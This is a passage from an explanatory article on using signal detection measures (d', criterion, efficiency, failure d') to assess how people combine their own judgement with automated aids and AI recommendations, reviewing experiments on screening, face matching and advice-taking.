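| Contingent criterion, ideal cut-offs | 3.09 | 93.9% |
| Follow the more sensitive of the two | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| No/no rule | 2.85 | 86.5% |
| Probability matching | 2.82 | 92.1% |
| Coin flip at disagreement | 2.21 | 86.5% |
| Person alone | 1.68 | 80.0% |

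The coin flip does badly because it follows the aid in only half of the disagreements, although the aid is right in 77% of them. The no/no rule has a much higher d' than the coin flip but is no more accurate, because it produces too many reports of signals. Its rank also depends on the person's d'. If hers were 2 instead of 1.68, she and the aid would do slightly better under the no/no rule than the aid would alone.

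### Orange or blue

Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley tested all seven strategies in their 2017 paper, *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in square images. The dominant colour made up about 52% of the dots. As a cover story, the researchers said the images were samples of a mineral with two strains. The aid was right 93% of the time, with a d' of 3, and the researchers told participants its accuracy.

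In the first experiment, 40 people saw the aid's verdict and a number showing how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". They then saw the image, made their decision and learned whether it was correct. Each person completed 100 trials with the aid and 100 without it, after practising both. The second experiment, with 37 people, left out the number. The third, with 36 people, restored the number and introduced a scoring system in which people gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

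The aid raised participants' d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The average rates correspond to a d' of about 2.0 without the aid and 2.6 with it. But the aid alone had a d' of 3, so participants would generally have done better by always copying its verdict. When the researchers pooled the experiments, optimal weighting predicted a d' 1.00 higher than participants achieved, equal weighting 0.92 higher, the ideal contingent criterion 0.69 higher, the no/no rule 0.46 higher, and following whichever was more sensitive, the person or the aid, 0.29 higher. Probability matching came closest, with a prediction 0.11 too high, and the coin flip's prediction was 0.27 too low. With an effective d' of 2.6 and an optimum of about 3.6, efficiency was only about 50%.

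Participants seem to have ignored the numbers the aid gave for the strength of its evidence. Their gain was no larger with the numbers than with a verdict alone. They could have used the numbers without any calculation, by following the aid when its number was high and overruling it when the number was low. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of remembering the aid's reading.

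Probability matching predicted the level of performance, but people were probably not doing it. If they had been, the aid's verdict would have shifted their criterion much further than it did. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted more flexible models, two of which fitted the data about equally well. In one, people settled disagreements by following the aid with a fixed probability, which could differ from person to person. In the other, a contingent criterion model with adjustable cut-offs, people moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated cut-offs were −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other, while the ideal values were about −1.19 and +1.19.

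The researchers tentatively preferred the cut-off explanation. The other model fit the data only if people's rates of following the aid were spread evenly from never to always, which the researchers thought implausible. The two explanations could be tested against each other, because someone who uses a cut-off will overrule the aid mostly when her own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random will overrule it as often on hard images as on easy ones.

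In later experiments, Bartlett and McCarley tried to make the aid's evidence more useful by presenting it as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a spatial display. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), reports that performance remained highly inefficient in every format. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extends the finding of suboptimal use from coloured dots to X-ray images. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people who compared pairs of faces with an aid's help also came closest to the least efficient models.

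McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. Something about how people treat an aid's advice seems to add to any general difficulty they have in combining two opinions.

### Bets on basketball games

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues (2022) tested probability matching by having participants decide whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games. Participants' pay depended on the results. Some received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and a control group received none.

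Participants had higher accuracy and a higher d' with the highly reliable AI than with the less reliable one, but their criterion did not change. They also followed the highly reliable AI more often when it advised against betting (reliance), but not when it advised betting (compliance). If participants had matched probabilities, both reliance and compliance should have tracked the AI's reliability. Only compliance with the less reliable AI fitted that model. Overall, participants gave the recommendations too little weight.

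Elder and colleagues conclude that when the payoffs encouraged risk, the AI mainly helped people recognize when to pass. A designer who saw only that effective d' had risen would not know that most of the benefit came from one kind of recommendation. Probability matching may still be useful for roughly forecasting how well a pair will perform, as Bartlett and McCarley recommend, but the betting results are a reason not to treat it as a description of how people decide.

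### Better aids, less efficient use

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's discrimination, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not. Efficiency, however, was close to ideal with the 60% aid and poor with the more reliable ones.

The irony comes largely from the way efficiency is defined. A person who ignores an aid that is barely better than chance loses almost nothing. Suppose the person with a d' of 1.68 ignores all three aids, each of which would have shared its graded evidence. Her efficiency would be 92% with the 60% aid, 40% with the 85% aid and 19% with the 96% aid, although her behaviour and accuracy would be the same each time. High efficiency with a poor aid is therefore not evidence that someone has judged its value well. Efficiency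 is also a poor basis for choosing an aid, since people made better decisions with the reliable aids, even though they used them inefficiently.

Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues varied task difficulty as well as the aid's reliability, giving each of 127 participants one combination. They compared the participants' performance with that of an optimal strategy. Participants were substantially less accurate than the strategy allowed, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when it gets better or when they need it more.

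The contingent criterion model explains why both changes make the problem worse. With equally common events and an unbiased aid, the ideal cut-offs lie ln[r/(1 − r)]/d' on either side of zero. For a person with a d' of 1.68, that distance is 1.03 with an aid that is right 85% of the time and 1.89 with one that is right 96% of the time. If a harder task lowers her d' to 1, the distance for the 96% aid grows to 3.18, so she should almost always follow it. A person who shifts her cut-off by the same modest amount in every condition will therefore fall further short of the ideal as the aid improves or the task gets harder.

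Douer and Meyer (2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*) similarly found in two classification experiments that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it.

A small study of X-ray screening at subway stations partly conflicts with this. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that people who received a simple "Danger" or "Safe" message outperformed the aid alone at every level of reliability. Their d' exceeded the aid's by about 70% when the aid was right 70% of the time, by 41% at 80% reliability and by 11% at 90%. When the aid also used two less confident messages, however, people's d' at 90% reliability was only 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. Each level of reliability had just six participants. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate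 than the aid, which tilts the comparison in favor of the remaining pairs. No one worked unaided, so we can't calculate how well the pairs could have done.

### When the evidence overlaps

The optimum of 3.40 assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. Bartlett and McCarley could guarantee this because their aid didn't examine the images. A computer drew the aid's readings at random, from one distribution for orange images and another for blue ones, so an image that was hard for the person was no harder for the aid.

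Outside such experiments, people and machines often find the same cases difficult, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. If the correlation between their evidence is ρ, the best possible score becomes

d' = √[(d'₁² + d'₂² − 2ρ d'₁d'₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

With a correlation of .3, the ceiling for the pair in the example falls from 3.40 to 3.07. With a correlation of .57, it falls to 2.95, and the person can add nothing to what the aid provides. A researcher who assumed independence would describe a person who copied the aid as 75% efficient, even though no strategy could have done better. Sorkin and Woods allowed for correlated evidence in 1985. Researchers who apply the simpler formula to real aids need to estimate the correlation, or they will blame people for failing to use information that did not exist.

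### Equal scores with opposite faults

Even with the right ceiling, a low effective d' doesn't show whether the person is missing the aid's failures or rejecting its good advice. Suppose two people, each with a d' of 1.68 when working alone, judge 1,000 cases with the 93% aid, which gives only verdicts. The table compares them with someone who uses the ideal cut-offs. Errors are spread evenly over signals and non-signals.

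| | Failures caught (of 70) | Correct outputs rejected (of 930) | Right decisions | Effective d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the aid | 0 | 0 | 930 | 2.95 |
| Overrules the aid freely | 30 | 30 | 930 | 2.95 |
| Ideal cut-offs | 17 | 8 | 939 | 3.09 |

The copier and the person who overrules freely have the same effective d' and the same efficiency, but the copier should trust her own judgement more often and the other person should overrule the aid less. To tell them apart, a researcher has to sort the trials by whether the aid was right, as for failure d'.

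Effective d' and accuracy allow one inference about why a pair is less accurate than the aid alone, which is that the person must have rejected more correct outputs than faulty ones. Each failure she catches adds a correct decision, and each correct output she rejects removes one. Participants in the experiments with coloured dots were right about 90% of the time with an aid that averaged 93%, so they rejected roughly three more correct outputs than faulty ones in every 100 trials. That figure would fit people who caught none of the seven failures and rejected three correct outputs just as well as people who caught all seven and rejected ten.

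A pooled score can hide poor performance on the trials where the machine is wrong. In the face-matching experiments reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, the researchers analysed trials with inaccurate AI predictions separately. Performance dropped steeply on those trials and sensitivity was lower, which they took as a sign of substantial overreliance. McCarley's group, working mostly from pooled scores and cut-offs, describes the opposite problem, in which people give an aid too little weight. The same person can have both problems, rejecting good advice on some trials and accepting bad advice on others. The face-matching researchers also point out that their participants faced no consequences for wrong decisions, so they may have had little reason to check the AI's predictions carefully.

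## The case for measuring bias and dependence instead

Some argue that the criterion, c, matters more than d'. In this view, an aid rarely changes how well people can see the evidence, but it does change their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they act. Lowering an alarm's threshold or adding a recommendation to a screen mostly shifts that criterion, so researchers should measure it and ask whether it suits the aid.

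Most of this work measures the criterion, c, for the task itself. A low c means a person is ready to report a weapon or malfunction, and a high c means they are reluctant to.

### Compliance and reliance

An aid that raises alarms also informs people when it stays silent, and its alarms and silences may not be equally reliable. A kitchen smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is usually wrong when it sounds and nearly always right when it is silent. The share of alarms that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and the share of silences that are correct is called the negative predictive value (NPV).

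Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that users' trust has two dimensions, compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (not acting when there is no alarm). In his experiment, students worked in a simulated production plant with a warning indicator whose validity varied between conditions. They partly adjusted to its validity, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the evidence they were judging.

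Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analysed how people should respond. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state the resulting rule that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. Failure d' combines the two responses, so someone who checks every alarm but ignores the gauges when no alarm sounds could have the same failure d' as someone who does the reverse.

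### The distance between two cut-offs

A person who uses the same cut-off whether or not the aid signals is ignoring the aid. Douer and Meyer therefore treat the distance between the two cut-offs as a measure of trust. A larger distance means that the person gives the aid more weight. Because this distance is calculated from people's decisions, strictly speaking it measures dependence rather than trust.

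To find the ideal distance, add the costs of errors to the rule for the contingent criterion model. If k is the cost of a needless report divided by the cost of missing a signal, and d' is again the person's own, the ideal cut-offs are

after an alarm: c = (1/d') × ln[k × (1 − PPV)/PPV]

in silence: c = (1/d') × ln[k × NPV/(1 − NPV)]

Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

distance = (1/d') × { ln[PPV/(1 − PPV)] + ln[NPV/(1 − NPV)] }

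The frequency of signals also cancels out, because more frequent signals multiply the odds that an alarm is right and divide the odds that a silence is right by the same factor. This is an advantage over a single c, which should change whenever the costs or the frequency of signals change. The ideal distance grows with either predictive value and shrinks as the person's own d' rises.

Douer and Meyer compared ideal and actual distances in a quality-control task. Sixty students, aided by a red or green indicator, judged whether rectangles came from a longer, "defective" population or a shorter, intact one. The researchers set the students' own d' by choosing how much the two populations overlapped.

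| Person's own d' | Aid's d' | Ideal distance | Average distance observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Both groups moved their cut-offs further apart for the better aid, which is what a measure of dependence should show. But the largest distance in the table, 2.0, is only about half the ideal, while the smallest, 0.7, is ideal. A researcher needs the person's own d' to know whether a distance is too small, so this measure can't fully replace sensitivity.

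Researchers have also tested response bias as a measure of how far soldiers depend on combat identification aids. With these aids, a unit on the soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet. If no reply comes, the other person may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. A soldier who depends on the aid will then need less additional evidence before firing. How much less he should need depends on how often a missing reply means an enemy, so the researchers also examined whether telling people the aid's reliability changed their behaviour.

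### False alarms and misses

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for malfunctions. The gauge malfunctioned on 40 of 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and another heard spoken alerts from a perfect aid. A third group's aid caught every malfunction but raised a false alarm on 32 of the 40 trials without a malfunction. The last group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 malfunctions. Both faulty aids were right 60% of the time, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

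Misses did not affect compliance. After a true alert, people with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41). People with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than people with no aid (0.91).

To measure reliance, the researchers looked at steering before any alert or malfunction had occurred, when people who relied on the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. Steering was worse with both faulty aids than with the perfect one. People using the miss-prone aid had good reason to keep checking the gauge, because the aid could stay silent during a malfunction. The other aid gave false alarms but never missed a malfunction, so people who kept checking gained nothing. False alarms lowered both compliance with alerts and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

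Dixon and colleagues also report how often participants agreed with each aid, and those rates can be converted to failure d'. Participants accepted 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. Pooling all correct outputs gives a failure d' of 1.85 and a c of +0.54 for the false-alarm-prone aid, and 2.68 and −0.30 for the miss-prone aid. Participants were more reluctant to overrule the false-alarm-prone aid, even though the two aids were equally reliable. This is good evidence that an aid's design shifts the criterion.

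The type of aid evidently affected sensitivity too. The groups' d' for detecting malfunctions was 3.03 unaided, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone one, and their response bias did not differ significantly. Shifts in cut-off explain part of this pattern. A single figure for bias averages the cut-off after alarms with the cut-off when there is no alarm, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. But on trials with an alarm, people with the false-alarm-prone aid reported a malfunction 93% of the time when there was one and 35% of the time when there wasn't, a d' of only 1.86. A change in cut-off alone would not have put their d' so far below that of people with no aid.

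Wiczorek and colleagues objected to the aids themselves, because each had one message that was never wrong. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and the miss-prone aid had the reverse. Few real aids are like this, and the perfect message may have made the other message's errors stand out. In their own experiment, 60 students had two seconds to find the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, after a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". One predictive value was always 90%, while the other was 75% or 95%. The cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so a miss was about as noticeable as a false alarm.

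The asymmetry remained, as PPV affected reliance but NPV had no significant effect on compliance. With 15 people in each condition, though, the study could have missed a modest effect of NPV. When only 75% of the red cues were right, people showed no reliance on the green ones, even though 90% of those were right. Under the rule for ideal cut-offs, someone with a d' of 1 should have raised her cut-off by 2.2 after a green cue, however accurate the red cues were.

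Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop relying on the absence of an alarm. This fits the experiment with bets on basketball games, where the payoffs encouraged risk and people's reliance increased with the AI's reliability but their compliance did not.

In the same experiment, cues with a predictive value of 75% made people readier to report a threat after a red cue, but task d' barely changed. It was 1.41 in the second block without cues and 1.46 in the cued block that followed, so a researcher who looked only at d' might have thought that people were ignoring the cues. With a predictive value of 95%, task d' doubled, from 1.18 to 2.39. Good aids raise the sensitivity of the person and aid together, and in the contingent criterion model they do so entirely through the person's cut-offs.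 Whether an aid appears to change d' or the criterion therefore depends partly on whether the researcher has separated the trials by what the aid reported.

### Recommendations that lower the bar

Benk and Miller make the same argument about AI recommendations. In their word puzzles, recommendations lowered the criterion but had no significant effect on task d'. The criterion fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations, and 0.34 with explanations. The fifth group, which explored the evidence without a recommendation, did not differ significantly from the control group. This suggests that the recommendation itself, rather than AI help in general, lowered the criterion.

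The criterion also moved with practice. People who received recommendations alone or with explanations lowered their criterion significantly between training and the test, while the control and exploration groups did not. Sensitivity improved in every group, and most in the exploration group, which was also the slowest. It took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

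Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue for designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But the baseline criterion in their statistical model was +1.16, a strong reluctance to report a theme. If themes were present in about half the sets and both kinds of error were equally bad, the ideal criterion would have been zero. A recommendation that lowered the criterion by 0.34 would then have reduced a bias people already had. A comparison with unaided people can't show whether a shift in the criterion is harmful, because that depends on where it started and where it should be.

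With only ten trials in each phase, d' is also much noisier than c. If five of the sets had a theme, one more correct answer on those sets could raise a person's hit rate from .6 to .8, which changes c by 0.29 and d' by 0.59. The sampling error of d' is always twice that of c, because c is half the sum of the two z-scores whose difference is d'. The standard errors for the shifts in c were 0.06, so those for d' would be roughly 0.12. A difference of 0.19 was clearly significant for c but would probably have gone undetected in d'. Studies with few trials will tend to detect a shift in the criterion but not in sensitivity, even when aids affect both equally.

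The pooled criterion fell, which may reflect the asymmetry found with alarms. It would hardly have changed if people had lowered their cut-off after "theme" by as much as they raised it after "no theme". The fall could mean that they complied with positive recommendations more than they relied on negative ones, or that the simulated AI recommended "theme" more often.

### What a wrong level of dependence costs

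A misplaced cut-off may reduce people's payoff a lot or hardly at all, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure mistakes by the payoff people lose. They define reliance (dependence, in the terms used for other studies) as the share of cases in which a person follows the AI, counting only cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's.

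Suppose there are 100 disagreements, and a careful observer could sort them into two groups of 50. In the first group, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 10%. In the second, the AI is right 30% of the time and the person 70%. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and always following the person gives 40. Following the AI in the first group and the person in the second gives 45 + 35 = 80. Combining the two judgements can therefore add at most 20 right answers to what the AI achieves alone.

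Suppose someone follows the AI in 70 of the 100 cases and gets 66 right. An ideal decision maker who also had to follow the AI 70 times would follow it in every case in the first group and in 20 cases from the second, and would get 72 right. The drop of 8 from 80 to 72 comes from depending on the AI too much, and the further drop of 6 to 66 comes from following it in the wrong cases. These losses are 40% and 30% of the possible gain of 20.

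Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. This is evidence against putting dependence first, because simply persuading people to follow the AI less would have barely helped.

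An experiment on predicting re-arrests gives that case more support. People who made their own prediction before they saw the AI's lost less through wrong dependence and slightly more through poor discrimination. In the third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that combining their judgements could add almost nothing. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy discriminated better than those who saw heat-map explanations, but lost about as much through wrong dependence.

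These estimates probably make people's discrimination look somewhat worse than it is. Guo and colleagues treated the patterns in the experimental data as exact when they calculated the ideal, so their ideal decision maker also benefits from chance patterns in the sample. But they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

The split can also mislead. Someone who can't tell the two groups of disagreements apart does best by following the AI every time, which gets 60 right. An ideal decision maker who had to follow the AI every time would also get 60, so the method attributes her entire loss to excessive dependence and none to poor discrimination. If she responded by following the AI in a random half of the cases, she would get only 50 right. Her failure d' of 0 is a better measure of her problem, which is poor discrimination.

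A simpler approach uses two rates. Guo and colleagues list Schemmer and colleagues among the researchers who separate cases where the AI's judgement was better from cases where the person's was. Correct switching is how often people change to the AI's answer when their initial answer was wrong and the AI's advice is correct. Correct self-reliance is how often people keep their initial answer when it was correct and the AI's advice is wrong. The 34% and 80% that Berger and colleagues report are rates of this kind.

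Within disagreements, correct self-reliance is H and correct switching is 1 − F, so

d' = z(switching) + z(self-reliance)

c = ½ [z(switching) − z(self-reliance)]

The two rates contain the same information as d' and c, and they don't require assuming normal curves. Reporting both rates also prevents a researcher from giving d' without the criterion. But as Guo and colleagues point out, the rates count all wrong choices equally. A person who follows the AI when it was slightly less likely than her to be right is marked down as much as if it had almost certainly been wrong.

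### Accepting everything or ignoring the aid

The strongest objection to failure d' is that it can be higher for someone who makes more mistakes. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every output is also right 90% of the time but has a failure d' of 0. A second person ignores the aid, like the doctors who overruled the AI at every disagreement, and is right 80% of the time. His failure d' is 1.68, although he makes twice as many mistakes.

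Defenders of d' reply that accuracy is the wrong standard when missing a failure is worse than rejecting a correct output. Out of 1,000 outputs, the second person catches 80 failures that the first lets through, and he rejects 180 correct outputs that she accepts. He therefore does better if a missed failure costs more than 180/80 = 2.25 times as much as a needless rejection. For an aid of reliability r and a person whose own accuracy is p, the break-even ratio is

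[r/(1 − r)] / [p/(1 − p)]

It rises to 4.75 if the aid is right 95% of the time and to 24.75 if it is right 99% of the time.

The reply works well when a rejected output gets another check, because a needless rejection then only wastes time, but it fails when rejecting one answer means choosing the other. Suppose the aid screens 1,000 bags, half of them with weapons, and classifies 90% of each kind correctly. A person who ignores the aid classifies 80% of each kind correctly. The table adds a third person, who obeys every alarm but uses her own judgement, also 80% accurate, when the aid gives no alarm.

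| | Weapons missed (of 500) | Needless searches (of 500) | Right decisions | Failure d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 900 | 0 |
| Ignores the aid | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1.68 |
| Obeys alarms, checks silences | 10 | 140 | 850 | 1.03 |

The person who ignores the aid now does worse than the one who accepts everything, however bad a missed weapon is, because he misses more weapons and orders more needless searches. He catches more of the aid's failures, but half of those are false alarms, and accepting a false alarm only leads to a needless search. He also rejects some correct outputs, half of which are true alarms, and he lets a weapon through each time he rejects a true alarm.

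The third person complies completely and does not rely on the aid at all. Compared with accepting everything, she finds 40 more weapons but makes 90 more needless searches, so her policy is better if a missed weapon is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless search, as it surely is at an airport. Yet her failure d' is lower than that of the man who ignores the aid and misses ten times as many weapons.

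## Does d' measure judgement of the machine or skill at the task?

The screener who ignores the aid has a failure d' of 1.68, the same as his d' for finding weapons on his own. This score can't reflect any knowledge of where the aid goes wrong. He catches its failures only because he is fairly good at finding weapons. If the same is true of people who use an aid, failure d' mostly measures skill at the task.

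### Why the two scores can be equal

For bags that the aid has flagged, an alarm is faulty exactly when the bag is harmless, so telling faulty alarms from correct ones means telling harmless bags from dangerous ones. Failure d' and task d' must therefore be equal for these bags. They must also be equal for bags that the aid has passed, because silence is faulty exactly when the bag holds a weapon.

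Under the contingent criterion model, in which a person uses one cut-off after an alarm and another when there is none, this number also equals the person's d' when working alone. Suppose a screener judges each bag on her own evidence and the aid's errors are independent of hers. The harmless bags that the aid wrongly flags then look no more dangerous to her than other harmless bags, so an alarm moves her cut-off but leaves her two curves as far apart as they are without the aid.

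Let D be her unaided task d', and measure her evidence against the aid's output from the midpoint between the curves. This evidence averages D/2 when the output is faulty and −D/2 when it is correct. If she rejects the output only when the evidence exceeds some value k, then

H = Φ(D/2 − k)

F = Φ(−D/2 − k)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. Therefore

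failure d' = z(H) − z(F) = D

failure c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = k

Her failure d' equals D however much she depends on the aid. Her dependence affects only c, which is half the distance between her cut-off after an alarm and her cut-off when the aid is silent. This result is derived from the model rather than from an experiment, and it holds only as far as the model's assumptions do.

### A low catch rate without complacency

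The table applies these formulas to a person who, working alone, is right 80% of the time and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. Signals and non-signals are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Failure c | Failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Right decisions | Failure d' | Task d' with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 80% | 20% | 80.0% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
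| 0.60 | 60% | 7.5% | 89.2% | 1.68 | 2.48 |
| 1.31 (ideal) | 32% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 1.68 | 2.78 |
| 2.00 | 12% | 0.2% | 91.0% | 1.68 | 2.69 |

The best user lets through more than two-thirds of the aid's failures, but she isn't complacent. Lowering her c to 0.60 would let her catch 27 more failures in every 1,000 outputs, but she would also reject 53 more correct outputs. Her failure d' is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how well she uses the aid. Task d' with the aid ranges from 1.68 to 2.78.

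Failure d' does fall if people stop looking at the evidence. Someone with the same skill might check 40% of cases, go by her own answer in those, and accept the rest unseen. She would also catch 32% of failures, but she would reject 8% of correct outputs. Her failure d' would be 0.94, and she would be right only 86% of the time. Both women have the same catch rate, but d' is lower for the one who is neglecting her job. This is a good reason to keep using d', even if it mostly measures task skill.

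### Cases that are hard for both

The equality also fails when the aid tends to err on cases that people find hard. Suppose the person who is right 80% of the time alone is right in 83% of the cases the aid gets right, but in only 53% of those it gets wrong. If she ignores the aid, her H is .53 and her F is .17, so her failure d' is 1.03 instead of 1.68. Her c is +0.44, so she also appears reluctant to overrule the aid, even though she is ignoring it.

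The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed show a similar pattern. Their rates of disagreement imply that people without advice were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong, or 69% overall. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, 69% accuracy with no bias would have given a failure d' of about 0.99, but the actual rates give 0.77.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, formally model how such overlap arises. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Two solvers who rely on the same textbook derivation, for example, have a lot of overlap. Someone who doesn't allow for the overlap counts the shared cues twice, once as her own evidence and once as the AI's. In the model, a more capable AI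 can then make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to double-count.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. They gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The overlap between their own information and the AI's was too small to show clearly whether they allowed for it, so the data are better evidence of underuse than of double-counting. Kong and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, training the AI to supply what people lack. This could raise failure d' without any change in the people using it, because the AI's remaining errors would be easier for them to see.

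### Separate cut-offs for alarms and silence

Calculating a single failure d' for all outputs means assuming that people are as reluctant to reject an alarm as a silence. Suppose someone with a true d' of 2.0 gives alarms no weight (k = 0) but is strongly inclined to accept silence (k = 1.5). Suppose also that alarms and silences each make up half of the failures and half of the correct outputs.

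| | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | .84 | .16 | 2.00 |
| In silence | .31 | .01 | 2.00 |
| Pooled | .57 | .08 | 1.58 |

She discriminates equally well after both kinds of output, but pooling them lowers her score by about a fifth. Pooling also explains the odd result for the screener who obeyed every alarm and checked every silence. Her failure d' was 1.03, but on the silences alone, where she used her own judgement, it was 1.68. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating d' separately for alarms and silences.

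Even separate scores will differ if the two curves have different widths. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, professional screeners searched images in their usual way and then with instructions to report weapons more readily. Their d' fell, although there was no reason to think that they had become worse at seeing weapons. The results fitted a model in which the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags is 0.6 times that for bags with weapons. On that model, a screener's measured d' falls by 0.4 for each standard deviation she lowers her cut-off. If an alarm led her to lower her cut-off and a silence led her to raise it, she would therefore seem less sensitive after the alarm and more sensitive after the silence, even if her ability to see weapons had not changed.

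### Scoring only disagreements

Berger and colleagues calculated d' from cases in which the person's initial answer differed from the AI's. Selecting cases by the person's own answer removes much of the evidence she uses to catch failures, although the choice seems sensible because a person who already agrees with the AI has little to decide.

In the derivation, the best user disagrees with 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of correct ones. She ends up rejecting 32% of all faulty outputs and 1.6% of all correct ones, or 40% of the faulty outputs and 8% of the correct outputs she disagreed with. Her d' is therefore 1.68 over all outputs but 1.16 within disagreements. The figure within disagreements would be 0.98 if she depended on the aid less, with a c of 0.60, and 1.26 if she depended on it more, with a c of 2.00. Restricting d' to disagreements therefore removes its main attraction, which was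 that it did not vary with how much the user depended on the aid.

When a person and the machine disagree, success depends on the person knowing whether their own answer rests on strong or weak evidence. In two experiments on judging moving dots, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people with better insight into their own accuracy combined advice with their own judgement more effectively. A low d' within disagreements may therefore reflect poor judgement of one's own accuracy rather than poor judgement of the machine.

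If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume, the rates from the ten datasets can be converted to cover all cases. People disagreed with 57% of the wrong advice and rejected 80% of that, or 45% of all wrong advice. By the same calculation, they rejected 18% of all correct advice.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice, all cases | .57 | .27 | 0.77 | +0.22 |
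| With advice, all cases | .45 | .18 | 0.80 | +0.52 |
| With advice, disagreements only | .80 | .66 | 0.43 | −0.63 |

Across all cases, advice changed the criterion but barely changed d', as the derivation predicts. If people had adopted the same amount of opposing advice at random, their d' would have fallen to about 0.62, so they seem to have adopted it mostly when their own evidence was weak. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from rounded averages over very different tasks, but it suggests that people had little or no separate skill at judging the AI.

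### When the aid's answer changes the evidence

The derivation assumes that people examine a case equally well whether or not they have seen the aid's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Participants saw an AI's two suggested answers to questions on which its confidence was low. A careful person could have answered some of the tedious or demanding questions alone, but even a wrong suggestion seemed to act as a shortcut that undermined the reasoning required. If so, the aid lowers D itself, and failure d' falls below the unaided score. However, the researchers inferred this from their reading of individual questions rather than from a measurement of how people reasoned.

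Sorting task d' by whether the aid was right can't show whether the aid changed people's skill at the task or only their cut-offs. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, task d' was highest when the computer marked an image correctly, lower with no computer help and lowest when the marks were wrong. A shift in cut-offs would produce the same pattern. If a person with a d' of 1.68 moved her cut-off by 0.5 to favour the aid's answer on every trial, her d' would be 2.68 on trials where the aid was right and 0.68 where it was wrong, even if she saw the images no differently.

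Some evidence also suggests that seeing the answer first does little harm. In the experiments with coloured dots, the aid's verdict appeared before the image. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* cites earlier work in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether they saw its verdict or the image first. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into categories, and correct cues from an aid did not change the efficiency of their decisions. However, these are quick perceptual judgements, and shortcuts seem more likely in tasks that need long and careful reasoning.

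### Evidence about the machine

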